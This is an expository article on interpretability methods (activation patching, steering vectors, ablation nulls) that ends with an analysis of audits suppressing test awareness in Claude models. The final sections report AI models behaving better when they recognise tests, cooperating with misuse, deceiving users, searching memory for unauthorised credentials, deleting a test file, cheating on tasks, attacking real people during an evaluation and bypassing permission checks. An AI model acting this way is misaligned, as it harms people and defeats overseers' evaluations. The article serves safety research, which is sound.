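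By contrast, intervening on a direction in the residual stream lowered the margin by 140.7%, enough to make the model score the wrong name higher on average. Removing the part of the direction that the name movers do not read left most of this effect intact.

Makelov and colleagues also suggest that dormant pathways could explain Hase and colleagues' result. An edit to an MLP layer can activate such a pathway whether or not the layer stores the fact.

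Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions and regard them as facts about how a network arranges its information. They also show that removing the disconnected part of a direction is an unreliable test. In the small network, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1). It splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and a second part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even the direction the network uses to compute its output fails the test. If the experimenter first scales the second part to length one, the output is 5, but the direction between h₁ and h₂ then passes too, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network with or without scaling.

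Wu and colleagues also point out that the 46.7% fall in GPT-2's margin changed only 4.2% of its predictions, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the effect's size in their original paper, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three such effects together could change the answer.

Copying the whole MLP did not lower the margin either, so the case against the GPT-2 direction does not depend only on the disputed test. The MLP could still contain two signals that cancel, as in the earlier circuit Y = U + A − B. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely, since the same reasoning would put canceling signals in nearly every MLP between two parts that communicate. Both sides can agree that an experimenter can influence the answer by intervening on this MLP, but they disagree about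 whether that makes the MLP part of how the model finds the answer.

### Many steering vectors with the same effect

In *Hase and colleagues'* experiments, several locations gave control over the same fact. Even at one location, several directions can give control over the same behavior. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a small enough change to an activation has a roughly linear effect on the logits:

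logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

The matrix J gives the rate at which each logit changes with each entry of the activation. Its null space consists of the directions v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding such a direction to v does not change the first-order effect on the logits, because J(v + v₀) = Jv.

Suppose an activation has three entries and determines two logits. The first logit is the sum of entries 1 and 3, and the second is the sum of entries 2 and 3. Adding the vector v = (1, 0, 0) to the activation raises the first logit by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding v₀ = (1, 1, −1) changes neither. So v + v₀ = (2, 1, −1) has the same effect as v, as does v plus any multiple of v₀.

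A real model has many more logits than activation entries, so an exact null space may not exist. J also varies between prompts, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that most directions have little effect in practice.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B were steered toward five traits, such as formality and politeness, and classifiers scored the outputs. Adding a random direction orthogonal to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Vectors from two extraction methods also led to similar scores, although their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. But both comparisons are between two steered outputs, whose scores would also be similar if neither vector affected the trait much.

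The logits fit the theory less well. In Qwen, adding the random direction changed the logits about as much as steering did (40.9 compared with 43.7 for formality). The random directions were therefore not in the null space, even if they had little effect on the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that replacing v with a random vector changed the logits even more, but this replacement also removes v's effect.

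They estimated the size of the null space from how much activations vary between prompts, but that variation doesn't show how much changing an activation affects the output. In Makelov and colleagues' network, h₂ never varies, yet changing it strongly affects the output.

The basic argument still limits what a steering experiment can show about a direction. It also explains why two vectors can steer equally well but have different effects when ablated. Ablation removes the activation's component along a vector, and that component changes when v₀ is added to the vector. In the earlier example of harmfulness and formality, v₀ was formality. So even if ablating one steering vector has no effect, ablating another that steers just as well might.

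### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscientists' methods on a device that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They then removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

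Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Each transistor does a simple job, such as helping to add two binary digits, while the game is a list of instructions that the processor reads from memory. A researcher could mistake a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong for a "Donkey Kong transistor", when that game just happened to need a job that the other two did not.

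If one transistor were needed only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, they would form a perfect double dissociation, even though neither belongs to a module for its game. Null effects are just as easy to misread, because a transistor may be essential for an operation that none of the three games uses while starting but that another program might need.

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated one simple operation. The equivalent for a language model would be prompts that isolate one step of a task. A part's role in that step is easier to identify than its role in a whole behavior.

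### Mutual manipulability

In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a stricter standard, called mutual manipulability, for deciding whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind a behavior. Changing either the part or the behavior has to change the other. A part can be necessary for the behavior, like the power line in the earlier factory example, without meeting this standard.

Ablation and steering test whether a part of the model affects the behavior. Researchers rarely test the reverse, whether changing the behavior changes the part. *The Neuroscience Lens* suggests doing this by training a model to stop completing sentences with the correct name, then checking whether its name-mover heads can still copy names. If they can, the result is ambiguous, because training might have blocked the behavior at a later step.

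According to Baumgartner and Casini's *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025), Craver's explicit condition for calling a part irrelevant is that both tests fail. Yet Craver also excludes changes in blood flow from the mechanism of a mental task because preventing them does not stop a person from doing the task. Only one of the tests fails in this case, since blood flow does change when the person starts the task.

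This creates a problem for redundant parts. A person who loses one kidney can still regulate the concentration of their blood, because the other compensates. Both kidneys are part of the mechanism, but the results for one kidney look the same as those for blood flow. Its activity changes with the behavior, and removing it has no effect. A null result on removal therefore cannot distinguish a redundant part from a by-product, even when researchers know that the part's activity changes with the behavior.

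In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter raise a more basic objection. Craver's standard requires interventions that change the behavior and affect the parts only through that change. But a behavior consists of what its parts do, so anything that changes it must also directly change some of the parts. For example, a new prompt changes the activity of a model's attention heads, and the model's choice of a name results from that activity.

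Craver revised the standard with Glennan and Povich in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021). Experimenters now change the input that starts the behavior instead of the behavior itself. As Baumgartner and Casini describe it, a part qualifies if it meets four conditions:

1. Blocking it while the input is present changes or prevents the output.
2. Stimulating it produces the output.
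3. It becomes active when the input produces the output normally.
4. Its activity in the blocking and stimulation experiments is of the same kind as its normal activity, and in an overlapping range.

The last condition would exclude h₂ in Makelov and colleagues' network, because h₂ is always 0 in normal operation but rises to 2 when the experimenter copies the mixed direction. This condition serves the same purpose as Kupfermann and Weiss's requirement that a command neuron fire in its normal pattern.

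A part can fail the revised test and still be relevant, as a single kidney does when it fails the blocking condition. Baumgartner and Casini criticize the revision because it gives researchers no way to identify parts that do not belong to the mechanism. They are right that this is a loss, but a rule that excluded every part whose removal had no detected effect would also exclude the kidney.

### Local, distributed, or dependent on the unit

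The localist view holds that particular components do particular jobs. Makelov and colleagues defend attention heads and MLP layers as meaningful units because the two seem to work differently. Tasks that rearrange information from the prompt often depend mainly on attention heads, while MLP layers contribute to recalling facts. Researchers have also found circuits that leave out most of a model's components. Punzo and colleagues found 20 connections for animacy, and disrupting other sets of 20 did much less damage, which is good evidence for the localist view.

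On a distributed view, the information is in a pattern across many components. Wu and colleagues looked for the signal in GPT-2 small that represents which of two names comes first. Copying one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 gave the expected answer in about 70% of cases, compared with 0% for a direction in any single head of that layer. The two heads that earlier researchers had considered most important together reached less than 20%, and the full effect required all the heads.

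The signal seems to be spread across the layer but concentrated in a few heads, since leaving out either of the two important heads caused the largest drops. These results do not show that a single head contributes nothing, because a head could shift the model's margin without changing its answer. The interchangeable groups of neurons that Yavuz found also fit a distributed view.

A third view is that whether a behavior counts as local depends on the unit of description. *The Neuroscience Lens* notes that a computation can look local when researchers study heads and distributed when they study neurons. In a microprocessor, for example, addition takes place in the arithmetic unit, but no single transistor adds two numbers.

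Where a behavior is located also depends on the directions used to describe the model. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if they describe their small network using rotated axes, the direction between h₁ and h₂ becomes the one the network uses to compute its output. They argue that describing a real model in a similar way would require mixing activations from different components, such as MLP layers and the residual stream, and would make the explanation more complicated.

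*The Neuroscience Lens* recommends choosing units on which several methods agree. Neuroscientists used this approach to map 180 areas of the human cortex, placing boundaries where differences in structure, function, connections and layout coincided. Agreement makes a boundary less likely to be an artifact of one method, although the methods could still be wrong in the same way.

A null effect applies only to the unit the researcher tested. If ablating each head separately has no effect, the behavior does not depend on any one head under those conditions. It may still depend on a direction spread across several heads.

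## Null steering effects in safety audits

Before AI companies release a new model, they test whether it will deceive users, help criminals or resist shutdown. Models often recognize these tests. If a model behaves well only because it has recognized a test, the results overstate how safe it is in ordinary use. Anthropic has therefore suppressed its models' internal representations of tests and checked whether the models then behave worse.

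A null effect in this experiment is reassuring because it suggests that the model would behave just as well outside a test. But steering that is too weak or badly targeted also has no effect, so a faulty experiment can make a model look safe.

### The suppression experiments

Anthropic publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* covers suppression in honeypot scenarios, which give the model an apparent opportunity to misbehave, and in longer audit conversations. In Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, suppression modestly increased some misbehavior, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, and had limited effects on other evaluations. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, adds that suppression reduced how often the model mentioned tests but had little effect on its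 unspoken awareness of them.

Anthropic built three vectors for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, by subtracting activations on matched prompts. The first contrasts agents that recognize a test with agents that don't. The second contrasts situations where someone monitors the outputs with ones where nobody does. The third comes from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when someone is watching.

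The researchers subtracted these vectors at every layer and token with a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average activation length in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that kept abnormal outputs negligible. As controls, they used vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station."

They then ran automated audits, in which one model puts another through many scenarios and a grader scores its behavior.

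| Behavior | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|
| Mentioning that the situation may be a test | Significant decrease |
| Cooperating with a user's misuse | Significant increase |
| Cooperating with harmful developer instructions | Modest increase |
| Deceiving users without being asked to | Small increase in the average score |
| Seeking power or preserving itself | "Limited" |

The increase in misuse was the largest effect. Even with suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 did without it.

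### Why deception barely changed

Suppression slightly increased deception scores, so the result is not strictly null, but Anthropic attributes the increase to marginal changes in the grader's ratings. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception even after suppression, so the null result that matters for safety is the absence of serious deception.

One explanation is that the model's honesty doesn't depend on recognizing tests. Anthropic has some evidence for this from an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words, although its descriptions can include invented details. After excluding scenarios that openly mentioned testing, the researchers found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. Unspoken awareness was especially common in some scenarios, such as those about shutdown, but the model's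 alignment scores were not obviously different there. However, this compares different scenarios. If the ones that look most like tests also offer the strongest temptations to misbehave, the temptation could offset any improvement from test awareness.

Low rates of awareness also limit how much suppression can change the average deception score. The researchers found no unspoken awareness in 71.3% of conversations. If suppression raised the score by one point in the other 28.7% and had no effect elsewhere, the average would rise by only 0.29. Separate results for conversations with and without awareness would show whether suppression had such an effect.

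The model may also have other representations of being tested that the three vectors miss. The Opus 4.6 result suggests this, because unspoken awareness mostly persisted during suppression. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview mentioned tests less often, but doesn't report what the verbalizer detected during suppression, so the model may have stopped talking about tests while still recognizing them.

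Two other findings make this more plausible. The researchers built a probe for test awareness from contrasting prompts, much as they had built the steering vectors, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's, so at least one of the two must measure awareness poorly. In a training transcript where the model deleted a test file, the verbalizer described reasoning about a grader over about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE unit for it. They suspect their SAE was too small to have learned one. Ablating only that SAE's units could therefore have had no effect even if awareness of the grader mattered. Suppressing the three steering vectors together as well as separately would be a simple form of joint ablation.

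A third explanation is that the suppression was too weak. It affected misuse and how often the model mentioned tests, but it may have left enough of the representation to sustain honesty. Subtracting a fixed vector also leaves the gap between recognized tests and other situations intact.

Testing a single steering strength can also mislead, as another experiment on Mythos Preview shows. The model had searched a running program's memory for credentials it had not been given. Strengthening an SAE unit for unsafe and risky code made the model refuse the task, while suppressing the unit made it pursue the task by ordinary means. Both interventions reduced the search for credentials. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased misbehavior and further strengthening reduced it. A researcher who tested only the strength at which misbehavior returned to its starting level would find no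 effect.

Finally, serious deception may be so rare that even a real increase is invisible. Suppose that the probability of a behavior is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), as in the earlier example, and suppression raises x by 1 for both misuse and serious deception:

| Behavior | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, x rises from −2 to −1 | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| Serious deception, x rises from −7 to −6 | 0.09% | 0.25% |

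In 1,000 conversations, misuse would rise from about 119 cases to 269, and serious deception from about one case to two or three. The underlying change is the same size in both cases, but an experimenter would probably report a large effect on misuse and a limited one on deception. The published scores are consistent with this explanation, because deception stayed in the lower part of the scale both before and after suppression, but they are equally consistent with the model being honest for other reasons.

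### When awareness of a test makes behavior worse

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, contrary to what these explanations assume. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so the belief in a simulation cannot explain every attack.

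If suppression makes a model more careful in scenarios like this one and less careful in others, the average may hardly change.

A model's belief about what a test is for may affect its behavior more than whether it recognizes the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how AI agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Naming the correct objective or a false one shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions. Steering with a test-awareness vector might therefore have little effect if it does not change the model's guess about the objective.

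### Suspicion of a test or suspicion of a user

The increase in misuse also has more than one explanation. It may mean that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would help with misuse more often in real use than in audits. But in the Opus 4.6 card, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic suggests that considering whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. In that case, doing so would also help the model guard against misuse in real use.

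For example, an implausible story about why someone needs a dangerous chemical could suggest both a test and a dishonest user. Steering with a vector that represents this shared suspicion would make the model less wary of both. The controls based on trains can't rule this out, because they only test whether any steering causes misbehavior, not whether the vector represents suspicion in general.

The same vectors at the same strength clearly affected misuse, but they may have done so by reducing suspicion of users. If so, the misuse result doesn't show that they suppressed awareness of tests, and it can't serve as a positive control for the deception result. The vectors' small effect on deception would then be weak evidence about whether honesty depends on that awareness.

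Thezvi thinks Anthropic's suggestion should be fairly easy to test. One way would be to apply the suppression to real misuse attempts in which the verbalizer detects no test awareness. If the model becomes more cooperative there too, the vectors must affect more than its recognition of tests.

### Effects that change during training

A feature's effect can also change as training continues. Anthropic's researchers compared Mythos Preview before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Cheating on tasks and taking actions beyond what the user wanted became more common, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common.

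The researchers tried to explain these changes with SAE features, but the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. They also found no clear relationship between a feature's effect on behavior and how much its activation had changed. Searching the training data for key phrases or commands was sometimes more useful, because it revealed examples that had directly reinforced the behavior.

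A simple calculation shows why activation alone can mislead. Suppose that a feature's contribution to a behavior is its activation multiplied by its effect per unit:

| Stage of training | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Middle | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Late | 4 | −0.5 | −2 |

The feature's activation never changes, but its effect goes from promoting the behavior to inhibiting it, so steering it in the middle of training would have no effect. Anthropic ran its suppression experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview, so the results may not hold for the final version.

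Results can also differ between models. In Claude Opus 4.7, which followed the Mythos Preview card by nine days, suppressing the representation of being tested increased deception more sharply than in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning. Because this kind of experiment can detect an effect on deception in at least one model, the limited effect in Mythos Preview is somewhat more informative.

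### From suppression to readouts

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) again includes suppression experiments. Its summary describes "concerning hints" related to test awareness and reasoning about graders, with only modest effects on behavior.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) analyzes internal activations by describing them instead of steering them. An AI investigator compares the descriptions with what the model wrote. Sometimes the model seemed to recognize a test, never mentioned it and behaved well. In other cases, it seemed to think the situation was fake and took an unauthorized action anyway. These examples suggest that awareness can accompany both good and bad behavior, but they can't show how the model would have behaved without it.

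For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic reports how often a judge connected test awareness to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the rate as 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behavior. The judge's score can't provide one, because it doesn't compare the model's choices with and without awareness.

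An informal experiment suggests that the effect of test awareness may have grown between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) gave both models a task that invited cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The line reduced cheating from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single environment chosen because it seemed especially revealing. Still, a null effect of test awareness in Fable 5.1 would be weak evidence about its effect in Fable 5.2.

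### What a stronger audit would report

Peralice's task could serve as a positive control for suppressing test awareness. Researchers would add the line about the benchmark, confirm that Fable 5.2 cheats less, and then suppress its test awareness. If cheating rises from 7% back toward 34%, suppression can reverse an effect of the model's belief that it is being tested. If cheating stays near 7%, the vectors probably don't capture the relevant belief or are applied too weakly. In that case, a null effect on deception at the same strength would be only weak evidence that honesty doesn't depend on test awareness.

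A stronger audit would also measure unspoken awareness during suppression, preferably with a method not used to build the vectors. It would report awareness, misbehavior and coherence at several steering strengths. If unspoken awareness fell close to its level in ordinary use while the text stayed coherent and deception didn't increase, weak suppression would be a less plausible explanation for the null effect. Anthropic has a rough baseline for ordinary use, since it found latent awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from its internal coding sessions.

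The audit should also include scenarios in which the unsteered model sometimes deceives users, and report the change in each scenario as well as the average change. Researchers should then repeat the main tests on the final model.

A report that calls an effect "limited" also needs to define the term with a number. An audit could set the largest acceptable increase in serious deception in advance, then use an equivalence test. If researchers found no serious deception in 1,000 independent conversations, the 95% interval would still include a rate of 0.37%, or 3,700 cases per million similar conversations. Audits concentrate on difficult situations, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower, but the interval would show which rates the experiment had ruled out.

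### The case for using weak nulls

A developer can reasonably reply that a release decision doesn't depend on proving that test awareness has no effect on behavior, because suppressing it is only one of several checks. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also reviewed training data, monitored internal use, ran behavioral audits and included external tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs. If a model behaves well in all of these, a null result from suppressing test awareness adds some reassurance, even if it would be weak evidence on its own.

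Internal use is especially helpful because the model rarely seems to mistake it for a test. Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and found no long-term strategic deception. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test should have more trouble passing this check. But everyday work may offer few of the opportunities for serious harm that audits deliberately create.

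The checks add less to one another if they can fail for the same reason. Suppose a model with hidden problems would pass the suppression test 60% of the time and deployment monitoring 50% of the time. If the two fail independently, it would pass both 30% of the time. If every such model that passes monitoring also passes the suppression test, the figure is 50%, and the suppression test adds nothing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this kind of concern, arguing that the card's reassurance sometimes goes beyond its evidence and citing test awareness and the similarity between the judge models.

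Researchers can also compare tests with real use without first finding the right representation. Hsu and Arnesen did this for six models, matching evaluations with production decisions that tested a comparable distinction. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when tested. The comparison covers how agents handle warnings, restrictions and obstacles, so it doesn't show whether a model would be equally honest outside an audit.
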